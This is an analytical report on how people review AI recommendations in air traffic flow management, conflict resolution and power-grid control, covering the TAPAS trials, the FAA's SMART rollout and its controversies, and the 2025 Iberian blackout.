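The flow managers agreed that level 3 was feasible a day ahead. They didn't think it needed many explanations, as long as the tool was effective and they could build trust by using it. Valle and colleagues link this view to the planning phase and to the staff's experience of CASA. Flow managers trust CASA because it solves the imbalances, even though its workings are a "black box" to them.

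Flow managers also accepted the arrangement in which the software applies the plan without anyone reviewing it first. If they accepted early automation because it left time for review, they would probably value level 2 most, since it lets them review the plan before the software applies it. The time may still have reassured them, because staff can correct the plan on the day of operation.

In the exercises, the software handled low and medium overloads efficiently but imposed very high delays when an overload was heavy or lasted a long time. Flow managers normally deal with heavy overloads by reorganising the sectors, but the prototype could not do this. Someone who had learned to trust the software by using it only in moderate traffic, even for months, would probably trust it too much on the busiest day of summer.

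### How the ten-minute prototype works

In the trial's upper airspace, controllers had to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of both limits. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes software that looks for conflicts by projecting each aircraft's path up to 10 minutes ahead. If the aircraft is close to its flight plan and on a similar course, the projection follows the plan. Otherwise, it continues along the aircraft's present course. The software recalculates every 30 seconds, when new radar and flight-plan data arrive.

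This method can give at most ten minutes' warning. For a climbing aircraft, the projection extends only to the next flight level. The software assumes a rate of 17 feet per second for its own altitude changes, and at that rate an aircraft climbs 1,000 feet in about a minute.

Each flight again has an agent, which can choose from 32 actions. The agent can move the aircraft up or down one level, turn it by 10 or 20 degrees, change its speed by about 7 knots, send it directly to one of the next four points on its route, or do nothing. Turns and speed changes last between 30 seconds and 3 minutes. Training penalises each agent for alerts, breaches of the separation limits and straying from the planned exit point of the sector. The agents also receive details of how the paths of conflicting aircraft cross, so they can learn to coordinate.

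The best version of the AI trained on 36 situations and resolved 90% of conflicts in six new test situations near Barcelona. The previous version, trained on 30, resolved only 67%. Another version learned the same 30 all at once instead of in successive smaller batches, and resolved 96% of conflicts in training but 37.5% in the test. Because the results varied so much, six different test situations could easily have produced a figure well above or below 90%. Even at 90%, the controller would still have to notice and resolve one conflict in ten.

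Controllers have little time to review a recommendation even when the prediction is right. Suppose two aircraft in level flight will breach the limits at 10:10, and the software reports the conflict at 10:00. If it takes a minute to pass an instruction to the pilot and the turn lasts 3 minutes, the controller must decide by 10:06. During those 6 minutes the software recalculates 12 times and may change its recommendation, while the controller also watches the other aircraft in the sector. If one aircraft leaves its planned path unexpectedly and the warning comes at 10:06, the controller has no time to review the recommendation.

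### The controllers' trial

Several months after the flow managers' trial, ENAIRE controllers used the prototype that worked ten minutes ahead in another three-day simulation. They handled traffic from three summer days in 2019 in two sectors above 34,500 feet, one sector at a time. The researchers connected the prototype to the Spanish control system, and a person played the pilots. Each controller worked without the planning colleague who normally assists.

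The tool displayed a table of conflicts, showing for each one the aircraft involved, the time and distance of their closest approach, and a measure of severity. It also ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the problem. The table first appeared on a second screen, but the team later moved it onto the radar display so controllers wouldn't have to look away from their traffic.

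Controllers understood the tool quickly and found levels 1 and 2 feasible. They preferred to see one recommended action, with the option of looking for others. They also wanted the recommendations to respect basic rules, such as not exceeding an aircraft's maximum altitude and not making a flight climb when it is about to descend. Vouros and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for differences between aircraft.

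Controllers tended to accept an instruction they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. This may be sensible, because two different turns can both be safe and debating which is better takes time. It may also be an early form of automation bias. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the accepted instructions caused longer routes or more conflicts later on than the controllers' own choices would have, which Valle and colleagues do not report.

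Participants disagreed about level 3, where the software issues instructions and the controller monitors it. They feared that controllers who only watched would gradually lose the skill to take over, a problem also studied in other forms of automation. They wanted warnings when the system was malfunctioning and thorough training in how to regain control. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, quotes José Manuel Cordero, who worked on both prototypes, as saying that controllers are "still ultimately responsible for their decisions". If that remained so at level 3, they would be responsible for instructions they had not chosen.

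The team also made the prototype malfunction at level 3. In every run the controller noticed and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues expected this, because the participants were well-trained controllers. But the participants feared for controllers who have spent years monitoring a reliable system. The test can't show how those controllers would respond, because the participants control traffic by hand in their normal jobs.

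The perfect record is also weak evidence about how often controllers would miss a failure. Valle and colleagues don't report how many malfunction runs there were or describe the faults. If there were ten runs, and controllers in general miss one such fault in five, they would still have had about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of catching all ten. Participants in a short trial of new software are probably also more alert to faults than controllers on an ordinary night shift.

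### What staff wanted to know at each horizon

In its public summary, *TAPAS*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking presents the project as a success for explanation, with a series of tests showing how explainable AI can improve trust. Valle and colleagues, however, write that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, and that seeing a solution's effects before deciding seems more valuable than reading the reasons for it. Neither trial compared trust with and without explanations.

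The controllers lacked interest in longer explanations. Most participants said that more information wouldn't necessarily have improved their understanding, because they could already judge the situation from experience. The researchers had given the ten-minute prototype no separate component for explaining its choices because they believed controllers have little or no time to explore one.

Time pressure explains much less of the flow managers' reaction. They too found that the tool offered more information than they would use in operation, such as how the algorithm had developed its solution at each 10-minute step. They thought such detail more suitable for training and for certification, in which authorities check a system before its use. For daily work they wanted totals by sector, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also wanted to be able to trace a result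 to individual flights if they had doubts.

In a finding more favourable to human review, Kravaris and colleagues observed that participants tended to open the detailed explanations when a solution was highly complex and covered a much larger area than they were used to. They apparently used the extra time selectively, where a mistake would be harder to see. Unfortunately, people are also least able to follow the explanation in these cases. Kravaris and colleagues concede that it is very difficult for a person to understand fully how thousands of flights interact.

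A preview of a plan's effects avoids some of this difficulty. A flow manager can see that the plan leaves 37 flights in a sector that should have no more than 33, without knowing why the network chose each delay. But the preview can't be more accurate than the traffic forecast it is based on.

### Two horizons and two different jobs

| | Flow managers, a day ahead | Controllers, up to ten minutes ahead |
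|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Could handle small overloads by hand, but not the whole area | Feasible |
| Level 2 | Helped with complex hotspots, but parts of a solution didn't always work alone | Feasible, preferably with one recommended action |
| Level 3 | Feasible if the tool proves effective | Opinions divided, with fear of losing skill |
| Information wanted in operation | Overall effects, with details on request | Brief facts about the conflict and the best action |

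The controllers' greater caution in the third row could come from the difference in notice or from any of several other differences between the groups. The two groups did different work, and a controller's mistake is usually more dangerous than a flow manager's. Flow managers had long experience of CASA, while the controllers had no comparable experience of software that issues their instructions. The flow managers' prototype solved a national problem and offered a decision tree, while the controllers' prototype handled single sectors with a short table.

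A clearer test would give people different amounts of time for the same job. Researchers could give flow managers ten minutes to approve some plans and two hours to approve others, insert known errors into both sets, and count how many the managers caught. The TAPAS team didn't measure how many errors people caught in either trial, apart from the obvious malfunctions. Valle and colleagues recommend measuring human performance more extensively. Several evaluators had also built the prototypes, which is normal at such an early stage but is another reason for an independent trial.

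### Later work

Later research has continued the technical side of the project. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained software to steer one aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide without entering a circular no-fly zone. At each step the software can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or keep straight. The explanation is a saliency map, which shows how strongly the network's highest estimate, $Q_{\max}$, responds to a small change in each input $s$:

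$$\text{saliency} = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s}$$

In Mehmeti and colleagues' example, the position of the no-fly zone has the most influence on the software's decisions when the aircraft is near it, and the target becomes more important afterwards. They take this as evidence that the software shifts its priorities sensibly. But the zone stayed in the middle of the square throughout training, so the software could not learn how its decisions should change if the zone moved, and its high sensitivity to the zone's position is weak evidence of what it learned. They report no trial with controllers, and the map leaves out what the controllers in TAPAS most wanted to see, such as the time to a conflict and the effect of the recommended action.

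*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) addresses a different limitation: existing software may fail to find effective manoeuvres that combine changes of heading, speed and altitude, especially when several aircraft are in conflict. A method that finds them might resolve conflicts that the TAPAS prototype would have left to the controller. But an unfamiliar combination would be harder for a controller to check in a few minutes than a single turn, and Valle and colleagues list disruptive solutions as one of the things that can reduce trust.

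## The FAA's SMART platform: AI recommendations before congestion forms

American specialists have used an AI planning tool on live traffic since September 2026, whereas staff tried the TAPAS prototypes only in simulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, calls the tool SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). It predicts where congestion will form and recommends changes to routes and departure times, which take effect only if people accept them.

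When critics ask whether SMART is safe, the FAA answers that its staff review every recommendation. The early results can't show how well staff do this, because they include the number of rerouted flights but not the number of recommendations that staff rejected.

### What SMART predicts

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, complains in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that none of the agency's facilities can see the whole national airspace in a unified way. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, adds that airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines. Two airlines may each schedule a sensible departure without knowing that they and a dozen others will need the same sector at 09:00. The problem may not emerge until the aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air.

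SMART gives everyone the same forecast. It combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, flight paths, weather, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. Its AI predicts where traffic will go and where it will exceed airspace or airport capacity. Specialists then use the platform to look for better routes and departure times. The fact sheet doesn't include what kind of model makes the predictions or how often they are right. Nobody outside the programme could work out SMART's predictions on paper, as a flow manager can with CASA's queue.

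SMART is part of Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), a larger replacement of the FAA's planning software. According to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA press release that announced the contract, FMDS will supply the data the national Command Center uses to balance traffic against capacity. SMART uses that data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

Ortutay and Funk of the Associated Press report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) that the FAA currently blocks off stormy airspace in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through safely. SMART is supposed to show how the weather will affect traffic over time, so that staff can close less airspace.

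But a rectangle also leaves a margin for error. In an invented example, a forecast made three hours ahead shows a 40-mile gap between two storms, but each edge could be up to 15 miles closer than predicted, so only 10 miles are certain to stay clear. If the possible error one hour ahead shrinks to 5 miles at each edge, 30 miles are certain. If staff approve the route early and the gap closes, pilots and controllers have to find another route while the aircraft are already in the air.

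### How a recommendation reaches a control centre

According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send each recommendation to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards it to the local air traffic facility. Managers there decide whether to carry it out. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the FAA says that local leaders can "accept or pass on" the suggestions. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

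Suppose a flight from Tampa to Dallas is due to leave at 14:00, and storms are forming across its usual route. At 12:00, SMART shows a shorter way around them. The airline needs 45 minutes to file the new route and prepare the crew, so the three offices have 75 minutes between them, until 13:15, to review it. If Washington and Warrenton take 20 minutes each, the local managers have 35 minutes left. If the forecast changes at 12:50 and SMART revises the route, the three offices have 25 minutes between them.

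The offices also know different things. The specialists in Washington can see whether the new route would add to congestion several states away. A local manager may know that a trainee is working one of the sectors, which a count of the controllers on duty wouldn't show. The local veto is therefore useful if the managers have enough time and information to use it.

The protection from three reviews depends on whether each office checks the recommendations independently. If each office independently caught 70% of bad recommendations, only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ would get through. If the second and third offices assumed the first had done the checking, 30% would get through. Automation bias could also weaken the review at any of the three offices.

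This is level 2 on SESAR's scale, where people have the final say. Requiring approval suits SMART fairly well, because rejecting a new route normally leaves the flight on its old one. That may use more time and fuel, but unlike failing to act on an overloading power line, it's unlikely to be dangerous in itself.

### A strategic tool used on the day

The FAA has given several planning horizons for SMART. The June press release said the platform would find delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", while FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead. At the September launch, the agency spoke of planning hours, days and even weeks ahead, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

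That range covers all three phases on EUROCONTROL's scale, which counts rerouting a flight around this afternoon's storm as tactical even if the aircraft is still at the gate. Reviewers therefore have no more time for that decision than for any other tactical one, even though the tool's name includes the word "strategic".

SMART's first tasks were mostly at the short end of this range. Shepardson reports for Reuters, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, that the plan was to start by rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather and later to coordinate schedules and routes before departure. At the launch, Bedford spoke of small changes to flight paths and weather advice to the Command Center. Any success in the first months would therefore be weak evidence about planning weeks ahead, where the argument from review time would be most convincing.

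Planning that far ahead would also bring in airlines as reviewers. They build their schedules around passengers' connections, crews and aircraft, so they have good reason to examine a proposal to move a flight by half an hour. Bedford told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage traffic instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. An airline that disagrees has a commercial motive to look for mistakes, but also to reject sound proposals that favour its competitors.

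Airlines seem to have become more supportive of SMART over the summer. *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*, a Drudge Retort post by LampLighter (2026), quotes a Politico report that the FAA's vague plans confused the industry for weeks, and that the confusion eased when the agency chose a more modest rollout. By the launch, the trade association Airlines for America was praising the project as one of the FAA's boldest in decades.

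### From contract to nationwide use in 141 days

The Air Current reported in April 2026 that the FAA was quietly developing SMART, that Bedford was leading the work personally and that three companies were competing for it: Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence. On 22 June the agency chose Air Space Intelligence. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years, covering both FMDS and SMART. Alaska Airlines and other carriers already used the company's software to help their dispatchers, but those dispatchers each plan for one airline, while the FAA has to plan for all of them.

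Limited operations began on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that day that the government would "slow roll" the tool, and that passengers might not notice a difference by Christmas. On 10 November, the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, which handle traffic between airports across the country.

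Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before wider use. If the evaluation began at launch, it would have run until 20 December, which means the FAA expanded SMART's use 40 days before the trial was due to end. The agency may have had good reasons, such as encouraging results or a decision to keep the number of recommendations low at first. But AVweb notes that the 10 November announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

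### What 180 rerouted flights can show

With the extension, the FAA announced that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since 21 September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That comes to about 30 hours of flying time and a little over 14,000 gallons in total. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes.

These savings come from shorter flights. The FAA's main aim is to prevent delays by coordinating schedules and departure times, and the figures don't measure that. They also leave out any effect on other traffic. A flight that arrives ten minutes early at a crowded airport may have to wait for a landing slot, or may push another flight back.

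The FAA reported no comparison group either. Controllers can shorten a route by hand, so some of the 180 flights might have saved time without SMART. If half of them would have saved 6 minutes that way, SMART's contribution would be 7 minutes per flight instead of 10.

A simple trial could settle this. Staff could approve a set of recommendations, carry out a random half and leave the other flights on their original routes. Suppose that flight times on such routes have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With 90 flights in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be

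$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{90} + \frac{15^2}{90}} \approx 2.2 \text{ minutes}$$

A real saving of 10 minutes would be more than four times that, so the 180 flights would have been enough to detect it. The second group would have flown just as flights did before SMART.

The figures are even less useful for judging human review. If SMART produced 200 recommendations and staff accepted 180, they rejected 10%. If it produced 1,800, they rejected 90%. A 10% rejection rate could mean that the software was good or the reviewers were careless, while a 90% rate could mean that the software was poor or the reviewers were too cautious. To distinguish between these explanations, the FAA would have to publish the number of rejections, the reasons for them and some later check on whether the reviewers were right.

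The pace was also very slow, at 180 flights over 50 days, or 3.6 a day. At 8 minutes per flight, one person could review each day's flights in half an hour.

Nationwide use could create much more review work. The analytics firm Cirium counted 25,586 flights on the Monday after the 13 November ground stop, according to Boston 25 News. The table shows the workload for each of the first two offices if SMART recommended a change for some share of those flights and each review took 8 minutes.

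| Share of flights with a recommendation | Recommendations a day | Review time a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 days, around Washington | 3.6 accepted | 29 minutes | 1, for half an hour |
| 1% of national flights | 256 | 34 hours | 5 |
| 5% of national flights | 1,279 | 171 hours | 22 |

The work would fall mainly on Washington and Warrenton, because every recommendation passes through both. In the 1% case, the 22 centres would each receive about 12 recommendations a day if each recommendation concerned a single centre. Recommendations would also arrive in clusters, because storms affect many flights at once. If half of the 256 came within three hours, Washington and Warrenton would each need six people reviewing without a break. In the 5% case, an office that kept only five reviewers would have less than 2 minutes for each recommendation.

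The FAA could hire more reviewers, group similar flights into one decision or let the software carry out routine changes by itself. The third option would move SMART towards CASA's arrangement, in which people approve the rule and software applies it. That can work well, but the FAA could no longer tell its critics that staff review every recommendation.

### Training, testing and who answers for a mistake

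The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, so it couldn't comment on the tool's effect on controllers. Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for SMART's immediate suspension. He had learned that day that controllers had received no training on the tool before the FAA introduced it at local airports, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*.

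A conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, Graham reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). Beyer still helped lead a 9 October letter in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports. They had also heard that frontline staff learned of the launch only days before or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

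In the letter, the lawmakers also asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or during an equipment failure, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. Responsibility is difficult to assign when a recommendation passes through three offices. A local manager who accepts a bad route makes the final decision, but may do so because Washington and Warrenton have already approved it.

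On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine both SMART and FMDS. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists the topics they wanted covered, including the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans for testing and certifying the AI, its staff training and its choice of the crowded Washington airspace for the first trial. The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability and would monitor performance against them.

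The same letter raised the possibility that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That word usually refers to language models stating falsehoods fluently, but the FAA describes SMART as a prediction tool, and Duffy has called it "dumb AI". Its more likely errors are a wrong forecast of where a storm will be, or an overestimate of how many flights a sector can take. These may be harder to notice than an invented fact, because a wrong forecast can look reasonable until the weather arrives.

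The FAA replies that people review the recommendations, SMART can't take control of an aircraft, and controllers still separate the traffic. Dave Riley, a retired controller who spoke to NPR, agrees that this limits the danger. But he doubts the tool will do much about the shortage of controllers, which forces many of them to work compulsory overtime.

The reply is most convincing about the worst outcomes, because a poor route doesn't cause a collision unless controllers or other safeguards also fail. It is less convincing about workload, because a wrong forecast could fill a sector that is already short of staff, and the same tired controllers would have to correct the mistake. It doesn't address the complaint about training. Managers who don't know when SMART tends to go wrong can reject its suggestions, but they have little basis for choosing which ones. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior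 FAA official, told the Associated Press that the agency needs a way to verify what the AI produces and shouldn't trust it too much until it has proved itself repeatedly.

The extension to all 22 centres sharpened the dispute. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART beforehand, and asked for an answer by 30 November. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. Such retaliation would be a serious problem for an arrangement that depends on staff being willing to object. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

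### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the extension, the government halted departures across the country. The outage began at about 15:30 Eastern time on a Friday and spread to 17 of the 22 en-route centres. Traffic didn't resume until 20:15. The FAA describes the outage as partial because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the ground stop, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

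The timing made people suspect SMART. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that evening officials were looking into a possible connection. Mullin also said there was no indication of a link, and the Transportation Department and the FAA repeated this the next day. Air Space Intelligence said neither SMART nor its integration with the FAA's systems had caused the failure. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA later ruled SMART out, noting that the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

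Findings published since then point to the telecommunications network. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the account Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals. Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

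L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, and has asked the manufacturer for a software change, as Hanson reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Both the FAA and L3Harris have reason to present their own conduct favourably, and they may keep disagreeing about how much blame belongs to the technician, the line or the routers. But both describe a network fault, and neither account involves SMART.

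The dates are weak evidence in any case, because a disruption can coincide with SMART's launch without being caused by it. On 21 September, the day SMART started, the FAA paused flights across the Northeast after an Amtrak construction crew in New Jersey accidentally cut a fibre line.

The ground stop does matter for the lawmakers' question about outages. SMART depends on data from many systems, and if they fail, it may lack current traffic data just when staff need a new plan. In their November letter, the lawmakers asked what backups exist for such a case. At the December hearing, Representative Hank Johnson urged the FAA to test and evaluate SMART and warned against confusing speed with progress, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

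The failed installation also shows that a long interval achieves little by itself. The contractor had 23 days between the two attempts, far longer than anyone has to review a reroute on the day, but according to Bedford, the technician still didn't know about the faulty line when he came back.

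## Electricity grids: options prepared ahead, and the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Grid operators have most of a day to check the next day's plan but only minutes to correct it, and automatic devices make the fastest decisions. When staff reject one of SMART's recommendations, the flight normally keeps its old route, but a gap in a day-ahead electricity plan is harder to repair because a power station that isn't running may need hours to start.

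On 28 April 2025, about 55 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years. The official investigations suggest that a plan made hours ahead left the control room with too few ways to keep the voltage down. They did not identify AI as a cause.

### What operators check the day before

An electricity market first selects the power stations that will run the next day, mainly by price. The transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage lines (in Spain, Red Eléctrica), then checks whether the grid can handle this selection. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that staff calculate the minimum conventional generation they need to control voltage through all 24 hours, based on expected demand, trade with other countries and the plants available. If the market has selected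 too few suitable plants, staff add more.

The standard safety test is the N-1 criterion, under which the grid must keep working after losing any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and each is due to carry 600 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry 1,200 MW, so the plan fails the test and staff have to reduce the flow or reroute some of it.

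Testing the loss of each element in a grid of 1,000 takes 1,000 simulations for each hour, or 24,000 for the day. Testing the loss of every possible pair would take almost 12 million for the day. Red Eléctrica runs its grid to withstand the loss of one element and, in some cases, two.

### What people can change, and what acts without them

| Time available | Typical measure | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
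| Hours | Start a gas-fired power station | Planners or control-room staff |
| Minutes | Switch a line, change exports, connect equipment that lowers voltage | Control-room staff |
| Seconds | Adjust generators to steady frequency and voltage | Automatic controls |
| Fractions of a second | Disconnect a line or generator to protect it | Protective relays |

Frequency control is automatic because a large imbalance between generation and demand can bring down a grid within seconds. The European grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Spain's last resort is load shedding, which disconnects users at preset frequencies. At 49.5 Hz, the system switches off about 2,000 megawatts (MW) of pumps that fill hydroelectric reservoirs, and at 49.3 Hz another 588 MW. At 49 Hz, it starts to cut off industrial customers and parts of the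 local networks.

Engineers choose these thresholds, like a relay's settings, long in advance, so they have to anticipate the kind of emergency in which the device will act.

### GridOptions: several plans instead of one recommendation

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses an AI tool called GridOptions to find remedies for overloaded lines. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. One of them, Jan Viebahn, works at TenneT and was the lead author of a 2024 paper on the tool, so this description isn't independent.

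GridOptions changes how lines connect inside substations. The lines meet at metal bars called busbars, and moving a line from one bar to another sends electricity along different routes. This is cheap because no power station has to change its output, but there are very many possible arrangements. A substation with ten connections and two interchangeable busbars can be arranged in $2^9 = 512$ ways. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool covers eight substations. If all eight were this size, there would be $512^8$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, combined arrangements, although many would be unusable.

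GridOptions searches for plans using quality-diversity optimisation. In a typical search of this kind, the software creates a plan, simulates it and classifies it by type, for example by which substations it changes. It keeps the plan if it is the best of its type so far, then alters the plans it has kept and repeats the process. The search ends with a good plan of each type, rather than the single plan an ordinary optimiser would produce. GridOptions scores its plans on grid security and on how complicated they are to carry out.

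An operator might then see a choice like this invented one:

| Plan | Highest line loading | Highest loading after any single failure | Switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 97% | 6 |
| B | 88% | 99% | 2 |
| C | 79% | 108% | 3 |

Plan C has the lowest loading in normal conditions but fails the N-1 test. Plan A leaves slightly more spare capacity than plan B after a failure, but needs three times as many switching actions, each of which could go wrong. An operator who knows that a crew is working at one of the substations in plan A might sensibly choose B.

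The design follows an approach called evaluative AI, in which software presents evidence for and against a range of options. An operator given a single recommendation may fall into the habit of accepting or dismissing it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect that comparing options will draw more on the operator's expertise, and so reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. Comparison also takes longer: if each plan needs 10 minutes of study, three plans need half an hour, which is practical when the tool looks up to 24 hours ahead.

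The three plans in the table offer less protection because they all depend on the same forecast and simulator, so a wrong wind forecast could spoil all of them. The tool doesn't yet estimate its own uncertainty, so plan A's 97% could stand for anything from 90% to 104%. Operators also can't enter a plan of their own to compare with the software's, though Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend letting them do so.

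There is still little evidence about the tool's use. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* reports that the tool showed even simple reconfigurations could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%, but that it is too slow for anything closer to real time than day-ahead planning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that operators keep full control over which actions to take. They don't report how often operators adopt a plan, how long they study it or whether seeing several plans helps them catch errors.

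### Assistants that warn when they are unsure

Software can also offer several options in real time. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which an assistant starts searching for remedies once the grid has left its safe state. It checks whether each remedy would still work after a further failure. The operator makes the final choice, and so has to compare the options while the problem is already under way.

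Another approach saves the operator's attention for difficult cases. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Marot and other researchers, in which an assistant sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own action. If an operator has an hour to check all 100 of an assistant's actions, each gets 36 seconds. If the assistant raises an alarm for only five, the operator has 12 minutes for each of those.

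This arrangement depends on the software recognising when it is likely to be wrong. GridOptions relies on the operator's judgement every time, but an alarm calls the operator in only when the software's confidence is low, so a mistake made with high confidence reaches the grid unchecked. Operators who have learned to take the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety may be slow to notice it. The alarm must also come while there is still time to act, which may be hours ahead if the remedy is to start a power station. The software's estimates of its own confidence are probably least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, such as those of the Iberian blackout, the first in Europe in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

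### Why voltage rises on a lightly loaded grid

Some of the energy on an alternating-current grid flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power can't travel far without causing large voltage differences, so operators have to manage it locally.

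A power line does both. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage $V$, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current $I$:

$$\text{net production} = aV^2 - bI^2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the line. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 180 Mvar when it carries 1,000 MW, so it absorbs a net 120 Mvar. If the flow halves to 500 MW, the absorption falls to a quarter, or 45 Mvar, and the line produces a net 15 Mvar. Reducing the flow on a line therefore raises the voltage.

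Spain had three main ways of holding the voltage down:

- Conventional power stations adjusted their absorption automatically as the voltage changed.
- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. A solar plant that absorbed 30 Mvar at 300 MW would absorb only 20 Mvar at 200 MW, even if the voltage was rising.
- Staff could connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to switch them by hand.

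Spain could have used its renewable plants more actively to control voltage. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW help do this, and the Portuguese grid had no voltage problem of its own before the Spanish grid brought it down.

### The schedule for 28 April

Ten conventional plants were available to control voltage on the day of the blackout. According to EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, this was the lowest number scheduled for any day of 2025 up to then. A generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, so it is evidence from the generators' side.

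In Bialek's slightly different account, a fire had reduced the number of plants and the replacement didn't connect in time. The replacement was probably the gas-fired plant in Andalusia that Red Eléctrica describes, but Red Eléctrica's staff requested that plant only after 12:22 on the day of the blackout, in response to disturbances on the grid. If it was the same plant, the gap in the schedule lasted all night in both accounts.

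The Andalusian plant needed an hour and a half to start, and staff expected it to be online at 14:00. For the plant to help when the voltage began its final climb at 12:32, the order to start would have had to come by 11:02, an hour before the first serious disturbance at 12:03. If the order had come at 12:03, the plant would have been online at 13:33, an hour after the collapse.

Planners had enough time the night before to replace the missing generator. Even if its owner had reported the problem as late as midnight, planners would have had 11 hours to order a plant with the same start-up time. It is less certain that one more plant would have prevented the blackout, since that depends on how much reactive power it would actually have absorbed.

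### Remedies that raised the voltage

Generators across Europe behave like weights joined by springs, and can start to swing against each other. At 12:03 an oscillation of about 0.6 Hz began in Iberia and lasted almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica suspects it was caused by a fault in the controls of a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe for about three minutes. Both oscillations lowered the voltage, which fell to 375 kilovolts (kV) at some substations on a grid designed for 400 kV.

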